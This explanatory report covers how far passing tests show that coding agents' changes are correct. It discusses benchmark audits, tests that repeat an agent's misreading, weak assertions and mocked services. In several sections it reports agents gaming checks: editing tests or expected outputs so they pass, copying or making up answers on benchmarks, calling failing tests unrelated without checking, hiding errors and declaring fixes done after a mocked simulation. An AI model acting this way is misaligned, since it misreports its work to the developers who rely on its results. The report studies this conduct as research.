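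SWE-Bench Pro, which Dan and colleagues later revised, was meant to be harder and cleaner than SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents and a researcher reviewed these tasks, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. Most faults made tasks unfairly hard. Low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent-assisted review and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

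Both figures are probably too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts wrong work produces no failure to investigate. Dan and colleagues reported a similar figure, with insufficient tests as the main defect in 34 tasks, or 4.7%. One of those tasks was to add a cache, a store of recent results. Its tests covered only what happens when the cache reports an error, so a cache that saved nothing and never found anything would have passed.

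### Security patches that stop one crash

Security work often begins with a single test, an input that crashes the program. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, examined what happens when a patch only has to stop that crash to count as a success. They gave 11 agents 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and checked each patch in stages. The top three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. When the researchers added other inputs that trigger the same vulnerability, their pass rates fell to 75–82%. When the program also had to handle harmless inputs correctly and pass the project's unit tests, about half of the patches still passed. Across all 11 agents, the crash test alone overstated success by a factor of 1.83.

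One such patch was for a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. mruby compiles a program and then executes the result. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler is supposed to pack them into a single list, but because of a wrong number in one condition, it sometimes left 15 arguments unpacked. The part that executes the program then treated the first value as a list and read memory it should not have accessed.

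The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the point of the crash to confirm that the value was a list. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar operation elsewhere still crashed. If the first argument happened to be a list, mruby now treated its contents as the full set of arguments and silently computed a wrong answer, which may be harder to notice than a crash.

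Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose proper fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, where a patch at the point of failure is most likely to be superficial. The results are therefore weak evidence about security fixes in general. Their final stage compares a program's output with that of a reference patch, so it could reject some acceptable alternatives. The fall to 75–82% is harder to dismiss because it comes from inputs that still crash the program.

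### Tests that reject correct work

Tests added to catch every fault can also reject code that does what someone asked. In the benchmarks, this error is at least as common as false passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task description did not give, and in 18.8% they checked for features that it did not mention. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, but these faulty tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

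One of these tasks was to get a tool that draws diagrams of programs to use type annotations. The developer's solution happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check its behaviour.

Other audits had similar results. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that a panel of judges flagged overly specific tests in 23% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks on SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues found that unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 Pro tasks, about four times the number with insufficient tests. In SWE-Gym, 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Zhang and colleagues repaired some of these tests by stating the missing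 requirement. In one case, the model went from no passes in eight attempts to seven after they added a single sentence giving a detail that only the tests had contained.

This makes both failed tests and the false-pass figures harder to interpret. An auditor who adds strict tests will reject more patches, some of them good. Dan and colleagues dealt with this by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, implement each revised instruction. They kept the revision only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This takes a lot of work (23 engineers spent 404 hours on the revision), but it tests the suite against an independent correct solution, which most projects never do.

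### From benchmarks to a company's own suite

None of these percentages can be used as f, the false-pass rate of a particular company's tests, in the formula for how often a passing change is correct. They give the share of passing patches that are wrong, whereas f is the share of wrong changes that pass. Wu and colleagues decline to pool such rates because each comes from a different sample of patches, judged in a different way. One audit cited here covers patches from leaderboard agents, another covers patches from a small model, and a third covers vulnerabilities selected because they are easy to patch badly.

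A benchmark's tests can be a stronger or a weaker check than a company's own. The benchmark's hidden tests come from a developer who had already solved the problem, and nobody may have written such tests for a new feature that an unattended agent delivers overnight. But benchmark graders often run only a selection of tests, while a company can run everything it has, including integration tests and trials on a copy of the live system. For example, the pytest change to the warning lookup would have passed the selected tests and failed the full suite.

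Overly strict tests do less damage inside a company than on a benchmark, because an agent working in a repository can usually read the existing tests and match the names and messages they require. Zhang and colleagues point out that a test requiring the exact wording of an error message is unfair for grading someone who never saw the wording, but reasonable for catching accidental changes to it.

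The kind of weakness to expect does carry over. The suites in these audits came from established projects, and engineers had screened the tasks on SWE-bench Verified one by one. Even so, the suites did not test a gap in one input but not the other, a number where the test had used text, or an option that nobody had thought to try. Screening by reading found few of these omissions, while running the tests on deliberately wrong code found many more.

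A company can do the same with its own suite. Bugs that reached its customers are a poor sample for estimating f because they all passed the tests, so using them alone would put f at 100%. Planted faults avoid that bias but may not resemble the mistakes its agents make. A random sample of the agents' own changes, judged by people who have not relied on the test results, represents those mistakes better, but it has to include changes the suite rejected as well as those it passed.

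Such a sample becomes more necessary as agents improve. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the tasks on the revised SWE-Bench Pro, which leaves almost no failures to learn from. The score also doesn't measure how many of the passing patches are wrong, or how many of the correct ones a project's maintainers would reject for reasons that no test covers.

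## Tests written or changed by the agent that wrote the code

In the online shop, unlike in a benchmark with hidden tests, the agent that wrote the checkout function also wrote its tests, so the code and the tests are based on the same interpretation of the request. If that interpretation is wrong, the tests can run properly, reach every line and detect every planted fault, but still check for the wrong answer.

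### A refund rule misread in two places

Suppose the developer's next request is: "If a customer returns an item within 30 days of delivery, refund the card. After that, give store credit." The agent counts the 30 days from the order date instead, and writes this function and test:

```python
def refund_method(order, today):
    if (today - order.placed).days <= 30:
        return "card"
    return "credit"

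def test_refund_window():
    order = Order(placed=date(2026, 3, 1), delivered=date(2026, 3, 8))
    assert refund_method(order, today=date(2026, 3, 31)) == "card"
    assert refund_method(order, today=date(2026, 4, 1)) == "credit"
```

On 1 April the customer has had the item for 24 days and should get a refund to the card. The code gives store credit instead, and the test passes because it checks for store credit.

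In other respects this is a good test. It runs both branches and checks both sides of the limit. It would catch a change from `<=` to `<`, a limit of 29 or 31 days, or a wrong value on either return line. But it would also fail if a programmer later corrected `order.placed` to `order.delivered`, and an unattended agent trying to get every test to pass again might undo the correction.

People who test their own code also repeat their misunderstandings in the tests. Mocks have the same problem, because an agent that misunderstands a payment service will write that misunderstanding into the mock's responses.

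### Slips and later regressions

An agent's own tests still catch many mistakes. If the agent had meant 30 and typed 3, the test would have failed and the agent would have corrected the number. The test also stays in the repository, where it can catch accidental changes to the function.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of an agent's wrong changes come from misreadings and 60% from slips, and that its own tests pass 95% of the misreadings but only 10% of the slips. The false-pass rate f is then 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10, or 44%. If the agent is right 60% of the time and its tests never reject correct code, a passing change is correct 77% of the time. Tests that caught every slip would raise that figure only to 80%, because 38 of every 44 false passes are misreadings. An independent check that let through only half of the misreadings would raise it from 77% to 85%.

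Some evidence suggests that more testing helps an agent. *Done, But Still Working* compared one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two agent programs. In SWE-agent, the model ran the repository's tests 12–16 times per task and solved 81% of one set of tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, it ran them 4–9 times per task and solved 75%. Work after the first passing test in SWE-agent corrected 24 wrong patches and broke 3 correct ones. However, the two programs differ in more than the amount of testing, and the better results cost 2.6 times as much.

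The protection against later regressions is less dependable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents 280 series of 20 requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, with the code as the agent had left it. In 23–43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke something that had worked while handling a later request, usually a feature it had built itself.

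In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to extend some decorators, which wrap a Python function in extra behaviour. It searched the project's history for earlier promises to users and found that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit", which it had made itself. It concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them. Two hidden tests from the earlier request then failed.

Regressions were rarer in *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where agents extended one feature in a single conversation and handled fewer requests, 3.6 on average. Among runs whose new behaviour passed the hidden tests at every step, 7.3% ended with part of the feature broken.

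### How often tests repeat the mistake

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often models' tests detect faults in their own code. They collected wrong solutions to short Python tasks from five models, then had the same models write tests. In one arrangement, the model wrote the tests in the same conversation, straight after the code. In the other, it wrote them in a fresh conversation that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one. Tests written after the code detected 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected 25%.

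The tests written from the description were not consistently more numerous than those written after the code, nor was their coverage consistently higher. Coverage was usually above 95% for both. In many cases, the tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less often. This suggests that the difference lies in the expected answers, and that the later tests triggered the faulty behaviour but accepted it as correct. When a fresh conversation contained both the description and the code, the tests did only 1.9 percentage points better than with the code alone. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap.

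Both detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues kept only faults that were hard to expose. The models were also small or dated, so leading agents may do better in both arrangements. The direction of the effect is more informative than the rates, because all five models found more faults when they had not seen the code. But they still missed three quarters of the faults in that arrangement, so writing tests in a fresh conversation only partly solves the problem.

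*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a small example of the same effect. A model asserted that a function's result was true when it was shown the correct code, but false when it was shown a buggy version. Across models, coverage correlated moderately or strongly with bug detection when the tests were written from correct code, but only weakly when the code was buggy.

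A mistaken assumption can also lead an agent to leave out the test cases that would expose it. *VerifierBench* (2026), which studies programs that models write to check other solutions, calls this "confirmatory self-testing". One model, Qwen3.7 Plus, wrote a checker that treated an omitted optional argument as empty, although the documentation specified a default value. Every solution it used to test whether the checker accepted valid work included the argument, so the error never showed, and more tests of that kind would also have passed.

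*FeatureArc* covers current agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Wang and colleagues compared the agents' last test run at each step with hidden tests of the new behaviour. The last run passed in 74% of steps. The code passed the hidden tests in 52.7% of those steps, compared with 45.2% of steps where the last run failed and 50.4% of all steps. For Opus 5.5, the hidden-test pass rate was almost the same whether the last run passed (68.6%) or failed (68.1%).

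Despite these numbers, testing may still have helped along the way. Agents usually keep working until their tests pass, so by the end they have removed most of the faults that those tests can detect, and the final pass is weak evidence about the faults that remain. A final pass was also more likely to be genuine if the previous step had passed its hidden checks (71%) than if it had failed them (24.5%).

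Wang and colleagues also looked at 239 steps where the agent's checks touched every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. None of these steps came after a failed step. In 54% of them, the agent had misread the specification or implemented the wrong logic. To check whether overly strict hidden tests could explain the failures, the researchers examined 60 of the steps. Every failing expectation was based on the requests or the existing code, and 34 of the 60 were stated outright.

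*Done, But Still Working* breaks down results by the kind of test that passed. In 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers took the patch as it stood at the first passing test run and checked it against hidden tests. When the agent had run the file where the hidden tests belong, 72% of patches were correct, compared with 60% when it had run other tests from the repository or only a script of its own. The agent had run only its own script in just 5% of runs, so most of the passes came from tests the project already had, and roughly three in ten patches still failed the hidden tests.

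The agent's own scripts were a weaker signal than the repository's tests by another measure. Stopping at the first passing check lowered this model's success rate by 8.7 percentage points when scripts counted as checks. When only the repository's tests counted, the drop in mini-SWE-agent was at most 3.9 points.

### Tests with little to check

A reader can at least see a wrong expected answer in a test, but some tests have no expected answer. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) reports a search for assertions in 86,156 changes to test files. The changes came from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, mostly from the first half of 2025. In 80.2% of the changes, the search found either no assertion or only a weak one, such as a check that a result exists. The rest compared a value with an expected one or checked for something specific, such as a particular error.

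The four fifths may include tests that do check the code, because many of the changes were edits to existing files, whose other assertions the search could not see. Among newly created test files, the share with a strong assertion ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The weak group also includes true-or-false assertions, although these fully check a function that returns only true or false, such as the leap-year function. On the other hand, the refund test would count as strong.

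Pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion were merged less often than those with only weak ones (59.7% against 72.6%), but they were also much larger and went to more popular projects. After adjusting for these differences, and for the agent, the language and the type of task, Banik and colleagues found that strong assertions were associated with 1.28 times the odds of merging, equivalent to a chance of about 66% rather than 60%. Reviewers may be giving some weight to assertions, or developers who use their agents more effectively may also get better tests.

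*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from nine TypeScript projects. Tests written entirely by agents had a median of two assertions, compared with one for tests with any human-written lines. In the three projects where the researchers could measure coverage, agents' test additions raised it roughly as much as people's did. These findings are compatible with Banik's, because Yoshimoto's team counted complete tests that had survived into the latest release, while Banik's team counted every edit. Neither study measured how many faults the tests detect.

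In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write tests for working code, then replaced the code with a stub, a version that does nothing useful. Good tests should fail when run against the stub. One function reads a mailbox, processes new messages and returns how many it handled. GPT-5.4 tested it on a mailbox with two messages, both already read, and asserted that the result was 0, that the program had made no calls to the mail server's update function, and that both messages were still there. All three assertions still held when the researchers replaced the function body with `return 0`. A test with one unread message would have failed.

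Raghavendra and colleagues report that failed submissions repeatedly combined many tests of ordinary cases with assertions too weak to detect that the function was missing. The best agent met all the requirements in 44% of attempts at the 90 test-writing tasks. Newer models have since replaced those agents, but the best of them in TestSuiteBench still missed nearly half of the planted faults. The agents had not written the code under test in either benchmark, so the cause was weak testing rather than a misreading shared by the code and its tests.

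### What a fail-before check can miss

For a bug fix, the old code can replace the stub, as in the fail-before check. Tests that pass on the unfixed code, like many in Xu and Wu's sample, also get merged. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) re-ran 30 merged fixes in which agents had tried to make software faster and changed some tests. The tests could run on the unfixed code in 28 cases, and they passed in 17 of those.

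Some of those passes are expected, because a faster function should return the same results as before, and a test of those results should pass on both versions. But such a test doesn't show that the new version is faster. Only 2 of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because of its performance. One test allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code did in 41 microseconds. Nine of the fixes either brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

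In 14 of the 30 fixes, the tests also missed a change in behavior because none of them tried the affected inputs, and the fix's description did not mention the change. After one such fix, a search function could no longer find a key that the user had inserted in descending order. The sample is small and covers only performance work, where a test that passes both before and after the change is more often legitimate than it is for a bug fix.

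For a new feature, a fail-before check shows almost nothing. Until the agent has written `refund_method`, any test that calls it fails because the function does not exist. Even one with no assertions would fail before the function is written and pass afterward. Comparing the finished function with a stub, as in *SWE Atlas*, is more informative. If the stub always returns "credit", the first assertion in the refund test fails, and if it always returns "card", the second fails.

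A test can also fail on the old code for the right reason and still pass on a wrong fix. Suppose the shop's old code gave store credit for every return. The agent's refund test requires a card refund on 31 March, so it fails on the old code and passes on the new function. Running the test on both versions confirms that it detects the change, but the new function still counts from the wrong date.

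Developers write better tests than the agent, but their tests have the same limit. In SWE-bench Verified, developers' tests that failed before the fix accepted many patches that a stricter audit later rejected.

### Edited tests and tailored code

An agent that can edit tests can make them pass by changing their expected results. This is often necessary, because a request for new behaviour makes some old expected results wrong. Of the 472 performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* that changed tests, 30% adapted existing ones. Many of these came from Mochi, a programming-language project that keeps files of expected compiler output. When Codex changed the compiler's output, it regenerated the files to match.

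The updates may all have been right, but regenerating a file this way would have turned any error in the new output into the expected answer.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent that, while working on a program for engineering calculations, changed its tests but not the code. The revised tests passed, but the code failed three of the benchmark's five checks. These results don't show whether the agent was correcting a test it believed was wrong or just trying to make the tests pass.

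Blatant tampering seems to be uncommon in routine work. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) examined 504 steps by four coding agents. The agents edited test files in 445 of them, which was expected because the task asked for new tests. No agent marked a test to be skipped, and no agent's version passed its tests while the original tests failed. If the steps were independent, the rule of three would put the rate of either event below about 0.6%. But the steps came from only 56 combinations of agent and repository, and if only those count as independent, the bound is about 5%.

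Other forms of gaming are more frequent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded by automated tests, and classifies 4.5–12.1% of the tasks as gamed, depending on the model. On a second benchmark, ALE, the range is 10.3–50.5%. The method checks for copied or made-up answers, so it does not count code written only to satisfy the tests.

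Code tailored to the tests this way is hard to count because it looks like a genuine but incomplete attempt at a fix. The mruby patch, for example, stopped the reported crash without fully fixing the underlying fault, and the test results don't show whether it was tailored to the test or was just incomplete. A reviewer deciding whether to merge doesn't need to know which, since running the code on new inputs exposes both problems.

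An agent can also leave a failing test unfixed and claim that its work didn't cause the failure. In *FeatureArc*, 367 steps ended with a failing test run, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the failure was already there, but the agent had done this in only 23 cases. Some of the explanations were probably true, since nearly half of the steps that ended this way passed the hidden tests.

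### Tests first, a second agent or hidden tests

An agent that writes its tests before the code can't copy expected answers from its own program. The improvement from 14% to 25% in Konstantinou's experiment is evidence that this helps, although the test-first arrangement also used a fresh conversation. If an agent writes the tests and then the code in one conversation, it can carry a misreading from the tests into the code. An agent that wrongly believes the refund period starts with the order will write the same wrong test whether it starts with the tests or the code.

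A second agent might read the request differently, but the results are discouraging when it reviews finished code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of ten models judge 2,180 implementations. These came in pairs, one correct and one wrong, written by the same model for the same request. The judgements were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Each model told the correct version from the wrong one in only 4–19% of pairs.

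Those reviewers could see the code, and seeing the code is what misled the test writers in Konstantinou's experiment. The 25% result is the closest measurement here of a second agent that writes tests from the request alone. Together, the two experiments suggest that hiding the code from the test writer matters more than adding another agent. They don't show how much a different model would help, because Konstantinou's fresh conversations used the same model that had written the code.

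Hidden tests are the strongest check on an agent's code if someone else wrote them from a correct understanding of the request. The agent cannot copy a misreading of the request into them, edit them or fit its code to them. But they take work to write, and they can still be wrong. In the BOBA experiment, a model that re-examined doubtful failures attributed about 17% of all failures to hidden tests that were stricter than the request or conflicted with it.

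A hidden test loses some of its independence once its result goes back to the agent. Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, and allowed one repair after each failed request. The share of series that ended with everything working rose from 51% to 59%, although the repairs also broke more things that had worked. With two of the models, they repeated the message for up to eight rounds, and more than 40% of the mistakes remained. A single message naming the failing tests achieved as much as about three rounds of saying only that verification had failed, but it also revealed what those tests checked.

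## What a mocked API test assumes about the real service

The shop's checkout tests also depend on the payment service's reply, wherever their expected results come from. In most of these tests, the test's author writes the reply that the code receives, instead of the real service sending it.

### Kinds of test double

Programmers have never agreed on names for these stand-ins. Gerard Meszaros uses "test double" as the general term. His *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* compares his terms with those of other authors, some of whom call his "stub" a "fake" and others a "dummy" or a "mock". Martin Fowler's *Mocks Aren't Stubs* (2007) follows Meszaros and distinguishes five kinds of test double.

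| Kind | What it does | Example in the shop's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a slot in a function call, but the code never uses it | An email service, in a test that sends no email |
| Stub | Returns fixed answers | A payment service that approves every charge |
| Spy | Returns fixed answers and records the calls it receives | A payment service that also keeps a list of the amounts |
| Mock | Holds a list of expected calls and fails the test if they don't arrive | A payment service that requires exactly one charge of 1,500 cents |
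| Fake | Really works, but with a shortcut that makes it unfit for live use | A payment service that keeps balances in memory and has no bank behind it |

In casual use, "mock" also covers stubs and spies. A stub returns the response its author wrote every time the code calls it, whereas a fake computes its responses and can therefore reject a second refund for the same order.

Testers also disagree about how much to replace. Fowler describes a "classical" style, which uses the real object unless that is awkward, and a "mockist" style, which replaces every object with interesting behaviour. Testers of both schools would replace the service that emails customers. Only a mockist would also replace the object that keeps count of the stock, even though the real one runs well in a test. An outside payment service is awkward to use in a test, so both schools would replace it.

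Tiwari, Monperrus and Baudry (2022), in *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks*, give the usual reasons for using test doubles. Tests run faster, have fewer side effects, and failures are easier to trace to one part of the program. Doubles also make tests repeatable, since a real service may be down or may answer differently from day to day. But Tiwari and colleagues point out that hand-written mocks follow their developers' assumptions about how the system behaves.

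### An order that ships unpaid

Suppose the agent's checkout function and its test look like this:

```python
def checkout(order, payments):
    reply = payments.charge(order.card, order.total)
    if reply.status == 200:
        order.paid = True

def test_successful_charge_marks_order_paid():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = Reply(status=200, body={"authorised": True})
    order = Order(card="test-card", total=1500)
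    checkout(order, payments)
    assert order.paid
```

For every charge, the mock returns status 200, the web's standard code for a successful request, and a body showing that the bank authorised the payment. The function checks only the status, and the test passes.

The real service uses status 200 to mean that it processed the request, and puts the bank's decision in the body. When the bank declines a card, the service replies with status 200 and `"authorised": false`. The function marks the order as paid, and the shop ships it without being paid.

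A careful reviewer might notice that no test covers a declined card and ask for one. The agent adds this:

```python
def test_declined_card_leaves_order_unpaid():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = Reply(status=402, body={"authorised": False})
    order = Order(card="test-card", total=1500)
    checkout(order, payments)
    assert not order.paid
```

Status 402 means "payment required", so it's a sensible guess, and this test passes too. The 402 is the only thing wrong with the two tests. Together they cover both branches and would catch a reversed condition, and their expected results come from the developer's request, which said to leave the order unpaid if the service declined the card.

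The tests show only how checkout responds to two specific replies. If the service answers a charge with status 200 and `"authorised": true`, checkout marks the order as paid, and if it answers with status 402, checkout leaves the order unpaid. To conclude that checkout handles declined cards, the developer also needs to know what the service sends when it declines one, which tests against these mocks cannot show. A version of the function that also checked the `authorised` field would pass the same two tests, so they cannot show which version is correct.

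### How a mock can differ from the service

A one-letter difference between the mock and the real service can break the code without failing a test. Suppose the service spells its field `authorized`, while the mock and the function that reads the field both use `authorised`. Every test still passes, but in live use the function never finds the field, and the shop treats every charge as declined. A difference in type can be harder to notice. If the service sends the text `"false"` where the mock has the value `False`, the Python condition `if reply.body["authorised"]` treats a decline as an approval, because any non-empty text counts as true.

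Even when names and types match, the calling code and the real service can interpret a value differently. Gregor, Hentschel and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Integration-Relevant Faults for Microservice Testing*, interviewed ten practitioners about faults that arise when services work together. Their catalogue includes a whole number that one service treats as dollars and another as euros. If the same person writes the code and the mock and assumes dollars in both, the mocked test won't reveal that the real service uses euros.

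A mock has only the business rules that its author adds, and some are easy to leave out. For example, a payment service might reject card charges below 50 cents. If a customer's gift card covers all but 20 cents of an order, a mock without that rule approves the remaining charge, but the real service refuses it and the customer can't complete the purchase. Gregor and colleagues heard about similar corner cases, such as empty lists that one service wrongly expected another to handle.

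Most mocks also give the same answer every time, whereas a real service's answer often depends on earlier calls. For example, the shop requests a day's orders to add up its sales. The mock returns three orders in one reply, but the real service returns the first 100 and a marker for the next page, so code that ignores the marker underreports sales on any day with more than 100 orders. Access tokens cause a similar problem because they don't expire in a mock. If the real token expires after an hour, a two-hour nightly job that never renews it will pass its tests but stop halfway through when run against the real service.

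If a payment service charges a card but its reply gets lost, the shop's code may send the request again. Some services recognise the repeat, provided both requests carry the same identifier. If the code generates a new identifier for the second attempt, the service charges the customer again. In the test, the mock approves both attempts, and the test passes because it checks only that the order ends up marked as paid.

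Delays can have a similar effect. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023), a study of failures between cloud systems, describes how Flink, a program that processes streams of data, overloaded YARN, which allocates computing capacity to it. Every 500 milliseconds, Flink repeated its request for any capacity it had not yet received. When Flink needed a lot of capacity, YARN took longer than that to respond, and the repeated requests grew to more than 4,000. A mock that granted the first request at once would have hidden the problem.

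A mock doesn't return errors or enforce rate limits unless someone programs it to. A real service might accept 100 requests a minute and answer the rest with status 429, "too many requests". A script that sends 10,000 receipts would pass its tests, then deliver the first 100 and skip the others. Coding agents make this worse by hiding errors. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding agents and app-building tools, and sorted the hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In one pattern, agents repeatedly suppressed errors to keep the program running. When a journal app's request for an AI-written summary failed, the user saw only the word "Generating…", and the error went to the developer console. A test whose mock always succeeds never runs the code that handles a failed request.

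A mock usually doesn't check permissions either, so it accepts any key or none. In another of DAPLab's examples, an agent gave the journal app a placeholder key for the AI service instead of asking the user for a real one. The call failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence ("Today was a good day…") as if it were the summary. With a mocked AI service, the feature would have appeared to work. DAPLab used tools from November 2025 and gives no failure rates, so its work shows what kinds of mistake to look for but not how often today's agents make them.

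A mock can also be accurate when the code is merged and wrong a month later. If the payment company replaces `authorised` with a new field called `result`, the mock still sends the old field and the tests still pass. No reviewer could have found this fault in the pull request, because the API hadn't changed yet. The same thing happens inside a single project. The Python documentation's *unittest.mock* page warns that after a programmer renames part of the code, tests that mock the old version will still pass, and calls this flaw "general to mocking".

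### Failures between systems that each work

Gregor and colleagues checked their catalogue with 16 other practitioners, of whom 94% had encountered incompatible components and 88% had encountered a service that did not match its own description. Agents often have only the description to work from, and a mock based on an incorrect description reproduces its mistakes. The survey was small, its participants came through personal contacts and a company forum, and they reported only whether they had ever encountered each fault, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the faults occur.

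Tang and colleagues come closer to measuring harm. They read 55 public reports of incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services, and attributed 11 of them (20%) to a mismatch between systems that each met its own specification. The median length of these incidents was 106 minutes. In one, Google had deregistered a monitor, which then reported zero usage. A second system, which sets resource limits, treated the zero as the expected load of Google's user-ID service and cut that service's allowance, causing an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail. The reports were often vague, so the 20% depends on a good deal of judgement, and companies tend to publish only their most serious incidents.

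The open-source part of the study covers 120 such failures among seven widely used data systems. Just over half (61) involved the data passed between two systems, and the largest group of these, 18 cases, came from wrong assumptions about how the other system's interface behaves. Spark, a data-processing program, depended on message numbers from Kafka, a messaging system, always going up by one, which they don't. In another case, Spark required that a file's size not be negative, but the storage system HDFS reported compressed files as having a size of −1. A programmer mocking HDFS for Spark's tests would have been unlikely to think of using −1 as a file size.

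Teams that use mocks to test for failures usually simulate an outage, in which the service is down or slow. Of the 360 bug reports Tang and colleagues sampled, 26 described a system failing to cope when another broke down, compared with the 120 in which both systems were working. The ratio may well differ for a web shop that calls a payment service, but it suggests that simulating outages tests for the less common kind of failure.

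These failures would often have been easy to detect. In 89 of the 120 cases something crashed or a job failed, so a test that ran the two systems together would not have needed a clever assertion to catch the problem. Such tests were rare. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another of these systems, and each was tied to one version of it. Tang and colleagues did not study whether mocks had hidden any of the failures. The share of crashes is also not a fair guide to the shop's position, because people report crashes more readily than wrong answers, and an unpaid order does not cause a crash.

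### Checking only that a call was made

Some mocked tests assert only that the code called the service, without checking the result. In Fowler's example, a shop should email the customer when the warehouse can't fill an order. His test checks that the program sent one message, but he notes that it doesn't check the recipient or the contents. In a teaching example by Tiwari and colleagues, a test of ticket sales checks that the code requested exactly one payment from the payment service, but accepts any amount.

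At worst, even the test's check that the code made the right call does nothing. Yelp's *assert_called_once* (2015) describes a test meant to confirm that a program had restarted a server. The test passed, but it would have passed with any made-up assertion, because Python's mock objects created whatever method a test called. The assertion therefore checked nothing. Since Python 3.5, misspelling "assert" has raised an error by default.

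A mock can also accept invalid arguments in ordinary calls. The EuroPython talk *What is this footgun called unittest.mock, and how to avoid misusing it* begins with a test that passes even though the code uses an argument called `rnicro_meters`, with "rn" in place of "m". The mock accepts the argument, but the service later crashes because the real method has no such argument.

Python's autospeccing addresses this by copying the method names and arguments of a real object and making the mock reject anything else. It is worth switching on, but it copies the Python object that the project uses to reach the service, so it can't check whether the mock's replies match the service's. In the payment example, it would confirm that `charge` exists and takes a card and an amount, but the test would still miss the 402.

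A mock can also record a real call and credit it to the wrong operation. Gao found a case in Django, whose command-line tools send their output through a wrapper object. The text may sit in a buffer until something flushes it, which means sending it on immediately. The bug was that calling `flush` on the wrapper had no effect. The developers' test for the fix used a mock to record flushes of the underlying output:

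```python
stdout.write('Working...')
stdout.flush()
stdout.write('OK')
assert underlying_flush.called
```

The small model Qwen3-Coder-30B added a flush to `write` but did not fix the wrapper's `flush`. The two writes then produced two flushes, which the mock recorded, so the assertion held. The patch passed this test and all the other official tests that Gao had selected, and the agent declared the issue fixed. A fail-before check would not have caught the problem, because the test did fail on the old code.

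Gao then cleared the mock's record after a write and called `flush`, and the mock recorded nothing. This arguably hardly matters, since every write now flushes itself and users would see their output on time. But the patch also caused an error when writing to output objects that can write but have no `flush` method, which Django had previously accepted.

Even with correct code, the test's assertion could hold without the one operation that the test existed to check. When Gao removed the call to `flush` from the test, the developers' own fix still passed, apparently because Python flushes the wrapper when disposing of it at the end. This was a human-written test in a mature project, and nothing about it looks wrong on a quick reading.

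Agents' own scripts can even replace the code that needs fixing with a stand-in. Gao searched 2,283 agent-written patches and confirmed five cases of this. All five scripts passed, but they also passed on the unfixed code, and all five patches failed when checked against the real code. In one case, which involved the order of database results, a mocked step supplied the results directly, so the code that orders them never ran. Two of the five agents submitted their work after their simulation succeeded. The search was far too selective to show how often this happens.

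### Whether agents mock too much

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked at 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025, in 2,168 projects that had set up a coding agent. Among commits that changed test files, 36% of those made by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the others.

Part of that gap comes from differences between projects. Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors within the same project. Where agents had made at least 50 commits, the median shares were 36% for agents and 28% for other authors, a difference they class as small. Where agents had made between 10 and 49 commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, which they class as a negligible difference. Agents therefore seem to add mocks somewhat more often than people, but the difference is smaller than in the headline figures. Some of the other authors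 may also have used an agent that left no trace in the commit.

The researchers counted a commit as adding a mock if its tests contained a new name that included "mock", "stub", "fake" or a similar word. This method detects mocks well (94 of 100 hits were right when the researchers checked by hand), but it doesn't distinguish a mocked payment service from a mocked date formatter. The count also doesn't show whether the real object would have been just as easy to use, whether another test covers the real connection, or whether the mock's answers were right, so a project with a high share of mocks could still have only accurate ones.

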